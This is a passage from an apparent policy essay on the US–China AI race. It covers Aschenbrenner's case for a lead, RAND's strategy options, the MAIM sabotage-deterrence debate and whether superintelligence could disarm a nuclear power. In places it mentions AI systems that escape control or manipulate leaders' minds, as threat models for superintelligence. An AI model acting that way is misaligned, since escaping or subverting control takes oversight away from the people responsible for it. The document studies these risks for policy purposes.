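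These statements include Aschenbrenner's reason for getting ahead but not his plan for using the lead. He wanted the United States to be able to slow down at the critical moment, whereas Sacks and Trump treat staying ahead as the goal itself. The administration's actions are also less consistent than its statements. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would probably not let its main rival buy these chips.

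### Whether a lead would buy safety

A leader that wants to use up part of its lead has to know how big the lead is. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances. The available figures measure different things. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the Chinese model Yi-Large had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on a public ranking more than a year after GPT-4's release. That lead is longer than the two months he considered hopeless, but probably shorter than the two years he wanted. By Segal's estimates for May 2025, the United States had five times China's share of AI computing power, which suggests a more comfortable position.

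Both figures are now old, and neither covers the systems that laboratories have built but not released. A government deciding whether it could safely pause would need to compare those systems, and it would have to rely on its spies for information about the Chinese ones. It would rush unnecessarily if it underestimated its lead, and it might lose the race by pausing if it overestimated it.

The United States could also lose its lead through theft. Aschenbrenner expected American algorithms to become worth as much as having a data centre ten or even a hundred times larger, but he thought security at the laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal them. He rejects the objection that stolen methods are of little use without the experience of the engineers who developed them, because Chinese companies already know how to run large training projects and somebody could explain the missing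 ideas in an hour's call. The theft of a finished model would be even worse, because a rival with a copy of an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, overtake the original owner.

Theft is most dangerous to a leader that has paused, because if a country stops for six months to do safety work, a model stolen from it will still be the best in the world during that time. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to lock down its laboratories before anything else. That would protect the lead, but it would also make American progress harder for China to observe, and Kreps's hope of avoiding a war caused by misjudgment depends on rivals being able to watch each other.

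A secure lead improves safety only if the leader chooses to use it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues say that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would make a safety regime an important goal, but that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They cite an attempt in early 2025 to dismiss all probationary federal employees, a group that included most of the government's AI staff. The administration could still change its mind if a system behaved alarmingly, but officials would need technical knowledge to recognise the danger, and the government was getting rid of people who had it.

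The companies that would have to pause are competing with each other as well as with China. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a plan in which the leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together and "burn the lead" on safety research. The pause could last only until the best company outside the group was about to catch up, so a company might have only weeks to spare even if the United States were two years ahead of China. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) estimates that Anthropic would have less than a month. To turn a long national lead into a long pause, the government would have to restrain every American developer near the front, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance have dismissed that kind of regulation.

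The proposed deal with China runs into Fearon's commitment problem, because Washington would promise not to interfere just as it was gaining the power to break that promise without penalty. China would therefore have good reason to act earlier, while it still had some leverage. Aschenbrenner recognises this danger. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes at the start, because every country would know it had only a limited time to disable the leader's data centres before that lead became permanent. He hopes the offer would discourage a last attempt at sabotage, but he would make it only once the outcome was clear. It would therefore do little to prevent an attack before then, when a rival might still hope to stop the leader.

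Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as proof that a leader can trade benefits for restraint, since the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that agreed not to build bombs. But that regime came after the Soviet Union had built its own large arsenal, and it mostly limited weaker countries. The closer parallel is the Baruch Plan, which Moscow refused. Aschenbrenner could reply that China, unlike Stalin, would have no hope of catching up. His plan therefore works best if China is certain it has lost, but that certainty would also give China its strongest reason to attack.

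RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* partly supports Aschenbrenner's view of treaties. It presents a mathematical model in which two rival states first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries, then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. Restraint can last if each state can detect cheating and has time to punish it, but the threat of punishment weakens as AGI approaches and that time runs out. Aschenbrenner is therefore right to doubt a last-minute agreement. But the model also suggests that states could sustain restraint if they built up their supervision early, and his advice to leave the bargain until victory is certain would waste the years available for doing so. The result depends on the model's assumptions about each side's aims, so it shows that early restraint is possible but not that Washington and Beijing would choose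 it.

### Whether China is racing

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American companies had invested far more heavily in AI than anyone in China, and he did not claim that China was already racing to superintelligence. He compared China with Google in late 2022, which seemed far behind OpenAI but was competing seriously a year and a half later. He predicted that Beijing would mobilise once AI was automating some software engineering and earning huge revenues, and he thought the United States should plan on that assumption.

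By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at companies such as Anthropic, but Rendall and colleagues still judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter on the rhetoric of the AI race, that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

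Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat. Some people who describe a race probably believe in it, and a financial interest does not make them wrong, but it is a reason for governments to seek evidence about China from sources other than American AI companies.

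There is less direct evidence about China. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China also has the means to compete and, if superintelligence would be as powerful as Aschenbrenner thinks, a strong motive. The lack of public signs of a Chinese programme is only moderately reassuring, because a government with a secret programme would try to hide it. The data centres and power stations that a full effort needs would be harder to hide, though China might build many of them for ordinary commercial AI.

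The history of the atomic bomb shows the danger of reading too much into either kind of evidence. The Allies raced out of fear of a German project that had mostly stopped, but Stalin turned a small effort into a crash programme right after Hiroshima. China might likewise hold back for years and then change course after a single American breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying there is a race. An American attempt to build a safe lead could then cause the close race it was meant to prevent.

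### RAND's Freedom of Action strategy

Researchers at RAND have questioned whether the race has a definite end. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes it as a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster during the race rather than on winning it or slowing it down. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger warns that countries become unpredictable when they act on fears about a technology that does not yet exist.

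In September 2026 RAND published a broader plan, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND thinks too much is unknown for the United States to commit to one course. RAND therefore recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the country spends money now so that it can still choose later. The strategy aims to secure an American advantage and to make sure that humanity survives with some control over its future.

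RAND compares seven possible strategies, which it groups into three families.

| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead the development of AI and suppress other countries' programmes |
| Coexistence | Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Coordinate informally, test systems and prepare to recover from accidents |
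| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
| Denial | Continuity of society | Build self-sustaining settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe |

The right choice depends on five unknowns: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits, whether people and advanced AI can live together stably, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether anybody can suppress a rival's programme. Aschenbrenner's plan is closest to Dominance, which RAND considers sensible only if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States can keep it. If the danger is close, RAND favours strategies that buy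 time. Aschenbrenner thinks a decisive advantage is possible and the danger is close, and he treats the lead as a way to buy time, which works only if the leader does pause.

To keep its choices open, the United States would invest in AI safety and in tools for verifying agreements, and would learn to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad. It would also modernise its security agencies and prepare emergency plans. The first two parts of this programme resemble proposals in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which calls for people who disagree about AGI to work on things that most strategies would need. Clark thinks the United States is actually following the Acceleration strategy, which he likens to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. He is not neutral, because his company helps to set the pace of AI development,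 but the official statements since 2025 mostly support his description.

Many of these investments would be useful whichever strategy the country later chose. Keeping Dominance available is harder to combine with the other strategies, because the United States would have to stay ahead and keep the means to hold others back. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attempt to dominate, and if they responded by racing, Co-development and a Moratorium would become less likely. RAND's model of restraint also implies that agreements become harder to enforce as AGI approaches, so a government that waited for more certainty could lose the cooperative options first.

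## A proposal to deter a monopoly by threatening sabotage

Aschenbrenner hoped that China would accept American superiority once it had no chance of reversing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that no great power would wait that long. They expect that a government that saw a rival heading for sole control of superintelligence would try to sabotage the project first, and they want to use this threat as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If every government knew in advance that a bid for monopoly would end in sabotage, none would have much reason to make one.

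The other two parts of their strategy are stopping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities from spreading and keeping the United States competitive. CAIS AF, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, recommended all three parts to the Trump administration for its AI Action Plan. Most of the debate since then has been about the deterrent.

### Why a rival would want to stop the project

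The three authors see a rival's superintelligence as a threat whether or not its makers can control it. China would therefore have a reason to intervene even if it didn't know how careful American engineers were or what American leaders intended.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, since nobody could enforce the promise once America had superintelligence. They also think even America's allies would be gravely concerned about loss of control, so a bid for monopoly could alarm friendly countries as well as rivals.

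They expect the critical moment to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, that could set off an intelligence explosion. Other governments would have to respond to that possibility even if they doubted it, because they could not risk their security by assuming that the leading companies were wrong about their own plans.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, question whether the leader would ever get far enough ahead to dominate. They point out that progress had been fairly gradual up to 2025, with China about six months behind, and that China could probably steal an American model if it wanted one. They also expect nuclear forces to remain a deterrent. A defender of MAIM, commenting under the article, accepted that rivals would have less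 motive for sabotage if the gap were sure to stay small. The commenter also suggested that stealing a model could count as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. If so, a government able to steal the leader's models might never need to destroy anything.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

A state would begin its sabotage with espionage, move on to covert interference and cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only if those failed. The last step would be a wider conflict against targets unconnected with AI. Escalating gradually would give the leader several chances to back down and let the saboteur show it was serious before a war started. Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are vulnerable at every stage, because the most advanced AI needs data centres too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the best hardware depends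 on fragile supply chains.

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation where neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Its three proponents wrote in Time that the pursuit of nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to the stability of MAD, and that they expected AI to follow a similar course. The early history of the bomb only partly supports this. The American monopoly ended because Stalin built his own bomb, and MAD came later, when both countries had large arsenals. Under MAIM, states would have to prevent a monopoly from forming, which nobody managed to do in 1945.

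MAIM also differs from MAD in that a state strikes before the danger has arrived, rather than retaliating after an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that this is a fundamental mistake. He says nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy.

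Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and find that AI lacks most of them and may lack the rest. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will survive the attack and will almost certainly reach their targets when it retaliates. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. None of these features clearly applies to a rival's AI project or to an attempt to sabotage one.

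Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this criticism applies the wrong test. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it does not matter whether a state's forces would survive a first strike. They add that the saboteur does not have to be identifiable, because fear of sabotage can deter a government that could never prove who did it. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That is a better comparison than MAD, but sabotage between the United States and China would be much harder, since both have nuclear weapons and Iran has none. The defender who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that poor visibility and unreliable sabotage make MAIM less stable than MAD.

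Part of the disagreement arises because the original paper both predicts that states will sabotage each other's projects and recommends that they preserve the ability to do so. The prediction could be correct even if the policy were bad. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the policy mainly by arguing that states will have a motive for sabotage with or without it, so organising the sabotage, with agreed signals and inspections, would be safer than leaving each government to improvise.

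### Whether rivals could see enough

For the threat to deter anyone, rivals must be able to see each other's progress, agree on what counts as crossing the line, act in time, set a project back for long enough, and keep the conflict limited. These conditions are condensed from a list of seven in *Refining MAIM* (2025) by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. Abecassis agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors that states cannot be expected to do nothing, but he thinks their plan does not meet most of the conditions.

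Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government watching a rival's AI programme can attack by mistake or fail to act in time. It might see China buying huge numbers of chips, conclude that a bid for superintelligence had begun and attack what was really a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new design that needed few chips and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count but may be a poor guide to how close a country is to superintelligence, because better algorithms can make up for less hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

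Spying can also make matters worse. An agent who copies a laboratory's results to measure its progress has also stolen them, and the victim cannot tell whether theft was the purpose. The threat of sabotage depends on good information about a rival's progress, but it would give the rival good reason to hide its work or spread false reports that it was behind.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line if it needs inspections to know that the line has been crossed. It could threaten something else, such as unrelated industries, but blackmail on that scale seems to have no precedent. The circularity is less severe if the demand comes early. A state could see a very large data centre under construction and insist on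 inspecting it before it opened. It would then be reacting to the building itself, whatever the AI inside could do, which is close to the alternative Abecassis himself prefers.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government that can't see what its rivals are doing might attack under any policy. But a policy of sabotage would add to the danger, because officers would have an attack ready and would be waiting for a signal that intelligence agencies might get wrong.

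### What would count as crossing the line

The clearest proposed trigger for sabotage is the intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks has described as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects it to take months and to be noticeable from outside. But companies approach full automation gradually. A leader could hand a little more of its research to AI each month, and no single month's change would justify an attack. Both MIRI and Wildeford and Delaney raise this problem, which strategists call "salami slicing".

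METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard the judgment would be. METR had access to the company's internal data, but its estimate of the speed-up still varied widely with the method. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgment from stolen fragments of evidence and then decide whether to attack.

MIRI argues that drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would not solve the problem. A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, so the rule would cover much of the work that companies do for paying customers. Developers also cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training by giving it better tools, so a laboratory might cross the line without meaning to, or without noticing.

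Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Courts likewise enforce laws that require "reasonable" conduct, even though the word sets no precise line. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory, where the lack of a fixed rule for shooting them down still makes Russia more cautious.

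These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they all concern acts, such as destroying another country's power grid, that a government can avoid without giving up much. An AI company, by contrast, earns money and prestige by getting as close as possible to the capabilities the threat is meant to deter, and its government may see each step as ordinary economic growth. A vague threat would therefore probably work better against a sudden push for superintelligence than against a steady advance.

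### Whether there would be time

MIRI warns that an intelligence recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Delaney points out that if the leader moved too slowly, China might keep up and the leader would never gain a decisive advantage. MAIM is therefore most relevant between these extremes, when progress takes months to years. Delaney considers this pace likely, but China would also have to recognise what the progress meant, and many influential people there doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence at all.

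The threat of sabotage could also push countries to act sooner. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before an attack came could then prevent the attack, which would give the leader a reason to hurry. Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, describes the same pressure on both sides. If each country expects to be attacked as it nears superintelligence, each may decide to attack first. This pattern is common in theories of accidental war.

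Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Inspectors can monitor both, and a state that saw a violation would have plenty of time to respond. But the rule would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and would turn MAIM into a ban on advanced development. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines like these if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a warning.

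### Whether sabotage would do enough damage

Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks might cause only a short delay. MIRI notes that developers monitor their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, which he admits are a limited sample, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, and both programmes continued more slowly.

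Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case on data centres than on software. A state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or spread its work over many sites, but both take time and money. Delaney adds that a country that suspected a rival of tampering with its AI might no longer trust that AI with military tasks, even if it ran perfectly. If the leader were only a few months ahead, a delay of similar length could let the rival catch up. But if each side delayed the other equally, the leader would keep its lead and the risk of monopoly would be no lower.

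In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's early response to the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether even a credible threat would deter a determined rival. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state's loss would be "essentially the same" whether it halted its AI programme or someone destroyed it, since it would lose the programme either way.

Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 to the leader and holding back is worth nothing. Sabotage would stop the project four times out of five but do the leader no other harm. Racing is then worth 20 on average, a one-in-five chance of winning 100, so the leader should race even though it will probably fail. To deter it, a successful attack would have to inflict a further loss of more than 25. If sabotage worked only half the time, that loss would have to exceed 100, the full value of the monopoly.

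Some of that extra loss would be the money the leader had wasted. Hendrycks and Khoja say the leader would also have to divert resources from research to protecting its sites. A cautious government might in any case dislike a gamble it expected to lose. But when national survival is at stake, MIRI doubts that delay and expense would be enough to deter a government. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the attacker regret it even if it succeeds. MAIM starts as deterrence by denial. If denial is unreliable, the threat has to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which raises the risk of a wider war.

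Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even against a leader determined to continue. Threats aimed at full automation might push the leader towards safer methods. If it ignored repeated warnings and refused to negotiate, its rivals would also know its intentions and could take "sober next steps". The first benefit is plausible, because a laboratory can often choose how much of its research to automate. But the next steps after cyberattacks and strikes on data centres would presumably be close to open war, which the deterrent was supposed to prevent.

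### Whether the conflict would stay limited

Wildeford and Delaney think that fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might well choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American position as proof that a vague threat can deter. If that threat protects the power grid, it may also protect the largest data centres, and so deter the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

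Custom also favours the AI developer. Training a model is a normal commercial activity, while firing missiles at a data centre is an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials realise what superintelligence would mean, and argue that pursuing total dominance could itself be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They observe that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Views can change, but if China changed its mind before Washington did, China would believe it was defending itself while the Americans would see an unprovoked attack. MIRI, like Wildeford and Delaney, adds that leaders under domestic pressure might refuse to back down even when compromise was in their interest.

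The original paper proposes building data centres far from towns, so that an attack would kill few people, and holding talks between governments about which projects would provoke a response. Delaney also mentions not adopting the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and would have less need for missiles. That conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to secure the laboratories against theft.

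### How likely it is to work

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 percent that threats or acts of sabotage would stop the United States from reaching superintelligence alone. He gets this by multiplying three probabilities. He puts the chance that China would expect an American monopoly to leave it almost powerless at about 70 percent. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI effectively enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happened too, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

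These probabilities are one researcher's judgments and are not based on data. Delaney gives the first two steps a combined probability of 42 percent. The final figure leaves out a risk that these numbers imply, which is a chance of about 17 percent that China would seriously sabotage American AI and the United States would not give way. War would be most likely in that case, though the Americans might instead rebuild and carry on. MAIM's supporters could lower this risk by making the American response more predictable. Better inspections would help, and so would a Chinese offer to slow down as well, which Delaney thinks would make it easier for the United States to agree.

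Delaney says that whether such a bargain would be desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks that safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of conflict to get one, but would see little reason to do so if they thought the problem was nearly solved.

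### Two alternatives from RAND

Mazarr proposes almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would gather as much intelligence as possible, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and make their societies better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr calls this "Resilient Equilibrium" and considers resilience the most important part. Resilience includes stronger cybersecurity, protection for power and water systems, and plans for working through a disruption. It also involves dispersing, hiding and defending data centres so that no attacker could expect to destroy them all.

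Mazarr bases his case on a different forecast, that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and be much stronger in some fields than others. Discoveries would still need testing and factories would have to make the products, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. The main dangers would then be separate harms, such as an AI-assisted pathogen or a system that escapes control, and bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent most of them.

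In early 2026, Mazarr also found that neither government was acting as though a decisive moment was near. Since then, according to the newsletter essay *We're all going to die?*, China's state security minister has called American AI a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. This is a sign of growing alarm, but a fear of cyberattacks fits Mazarr's list of separate harms at least as well as it fits a fear of monopoly.

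The weak point is the promise of restraint. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust to rely on promises alone, and a country that thought it was about to lose permanently would have the strongest reason to break one. Hiding and hardening data centres could also alarm the other side. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat the same measures, during a race, as evidence that a country was preparing a bid for dominance. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, a rival has time to find out that no such bid is under way. If progress is fast, the rival may not have that time, and a country seeking a monopoly would also want hidden, well-protected data centres.

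Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026 also concentrates on making attacks fail. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to keep working through an attack and develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give its opponents. An enemy that could neither cripple American AI nor win quickly with its own would gain little by striking. Frelinger and Mueller model the strategy on the changes that stabilised the Cold War, when each superpower became confident that it could survive a surprise attack and respond.

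Unlike MAIM, AGI Rideout does not require anyone to decide when a rival has gone too far, and the United States could begin it alone. The preparations would also be useful if the threat turned out to be something else. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), argues that countries that recover better from ordinary AI accidents could gain a decisive competitive advantage over time. But neither resilience nor a defence against AI-enabled weapons would stop a leader from racing or from losing control of what it built. The strategy also assumes that defenders can keep up with whatever AI invents. If a sole holder could overwhelm every defence, its rivals could not safely ride out the transition and would again consider attacking beforehand.

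### If the deterrent fails

Some objections to MAIM also weaken the claim that a monopoly would be destabilising. If AI progress is gradual, or rivals can steal what they need, or their nuclear forces still protect them, they have less to fear from falling behind and less reason to attack. Other objections are that states cannot see each other's progress, agree on a red line or do enough damage through sabotage. If those are right, only the deterrent fails. The losing side would be just as afraid, and the leader would have less reason to stop.

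A government could then be in more danger than under a working version of MAIM. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that a country could respond in extreme ways if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing, because it would see a threat to its existence. If limited sabotage would achieve nothing, that country can only accept the monopoly or try something more violent. Hendrycks and Khoja single out Russia, whose AI programme is weak, as a country that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

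## Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

A state that failed to stop a rival's superintelligence would still have its nuclear weapons. The claim that a single holder would be destabilising is strongest if that holder could take away the state's ability to retaliate, as Aschenbrenner assumes in his case for complete dominance.

### Three ways to prevent retaliation

In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, described three routes to disarming a nuclear power. An attacker could destroy the entire arsenal at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry launch orders. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim fired back.

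To destroy the arsenal, the attacker has to find every weapon that moves. Submarines are the hardest to find because they have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find them by combining faint traces from thousands of sensors. Missile launchers on lorries may be easier, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. The former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller fears that both submarines and mobile launchers are becoming detectable, according to *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, the Arms Control Association's review of a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist.

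Lalwani and Winter-Levy think cyberattacks on command networks may be the most plausible way to disarm a nuclear power. A bunker 700 metres underground is safe from a better-aimed missile, but the digital links between leaders and their weapons are more exposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that autonomous weapons might knock out command posts, and even the nuclear weapons themselves, unusually fast.

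Missile defence could make up for failures on the other two routes. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, a state with a truly effective defence could strike first without fear of retaliation, even if its attack left some enemy weapons intact.

### Why Fearon expects retaliation to survive

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that none of this is likely to become reliable. He intends the argument to cover superintelligence as well as weaker AI.

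Fearon begins by noting that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so the size of a country's economy and armed forces matters much less for its survival. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its bombs make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

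Fearon objects to answering every obstacle by imagining a further ability for the AI. If superintelligence could do anything that physics allows, no defence would be worth discussing. Racing to build it would make little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He looks for limits that would apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no computer can know the choice before the order goes out. A war depends on more information than anyone could collect. Turning a weapon design into a working force takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

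A disarming strike faces most of these limits at once. The attacker has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same time, and any of the thousands of steps involved could go wrong. Because the attacker can't rehearse against the real target, it has to estimate its chance of success from simulations. Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether a superintelligence's simulations were better than ours or badly misleading.

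Even without advanced AI of its own, the defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys and spreading its weapons over more places. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, it could move them into large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Geist goes further than Fearon and argues that no possible computer could combine all the sensor data needed for such a strike. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of Geist's book, Karadeniz (2025) summarises Geist's view that mobility and ambiguity keep defeating detection, however good the sensors become.

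The effects of a cyberattack on command networks would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered. States can reduce the danger by physically disconnecting these systems from outside networks ("air-gapping") and by protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

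Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. An opponent can use missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or build more missiles than the defence can handle. It can also deliver bombs by other means. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon concedes that he has no answer to a system that could control the minds of a country's leaders and officers, though he suspects nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed. He thinks this would lead to a costly arms race and more dangerous crises, but probably not to a planned attack.

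Fearon guesses that the spread of mass-casualty weapons to small groups is the larger danger. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, some of the world's eight billion people would try. Governments can deter each other from using such weapons, and they have to worry about infecting their own populations. Terrorists are harder to restrain, and laboratories can have accidents. Fearon hopes that the United States and China would cooperate on this, as Washington and Moscow once did to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But controls would be harder to agree on, because open access to the same biology would bring enormous benefits. This danger grows with the number of people who have access to the technology, so a sole holder that kept its system locked away might reduce it.

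### How reliable a first strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has the same probability of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is that probability raised to the 200th power.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
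| 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

A strike with a 99 percent chance of destroying each warhead will therefore usually leave at least one. For the attacker to be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the chance of missing each one must be no more than about one in 20,000. If each warhead has a 1 percent chance of surviving the strike and the attacker's missile defence stops 90 percent of the survivors, only one in a thousand gets through, and the chance that none arrives rises from 13 to 82 percent.

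But warheads share submarines, codes and radio links, so one flaw can disable many of them at once. Winter-Levy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Suppose the whole arsenal were on one such submarine, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of sinking it. The average number of surviving warheads would still be two, but the chance that none survived would be 99 percent, instead of the 13 percent it would be if each warhead's survival were independent. With ten submarines carrying twenty warheads each, and an independent 99 percent chance of sinking each one, it would be about 90 percent. A flaw in the command network could have the same effect on weapons of every kind. This is a good reason to keep several kinds of weapon with separate communications, as the United States does with its submarines, bombers and land-based missiles.

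Shared flaws can also ruin the attack. If the same AI tells real launchers from decoys everywhere, one mistake could spare many launchers. If the chance of such a mistake is 10 percent, and each warhead would otherwise have a 99.9 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all falls from 82 to about 74 percent. Better missiles could not raise it above 90 percent. The attacker's decision then depends more on its confidence in the AI's ability to identify launchers, which it cannot fully test, than on its weapons.

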